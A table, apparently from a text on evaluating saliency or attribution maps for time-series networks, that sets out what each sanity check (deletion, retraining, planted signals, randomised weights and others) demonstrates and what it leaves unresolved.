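|---|---|---|
| Planted signal | The map finds where the data carry information | Whether the network used all of the signal, or only the signal |
| Deletion of many inputs together | The output responds to the highlighted inputs as a set | Whether lost evidence or an off-distribution input caused the response; whether opposite effects cancelled |
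| Retraining after deletion | The highlighted inputs carried information that other inputs could not replace | What the original network used |
| Deletion after training with noise | The output responds to the highlighted inputs, with less doubt about off-distribution inputs | How the map performs on a network trained without noise |
| Spread of results across series | The method works for most series as well as on average | Whether a small change means a bad map or redundant evidence |
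| Cumulative prediction difference and preservation | High-ranked inputs move the output more than low-ranked ones, in either direction | Whether the movement reflects evidence, the order of removal or new jumps in the series |
| Moving the signal or exchanging features | The map follows the evidence | Whether the map is right in any one position; whether a change came from the network |
| Randomised weights | The map depends on what the network learned | Whether it reflects what the network learned correctly |
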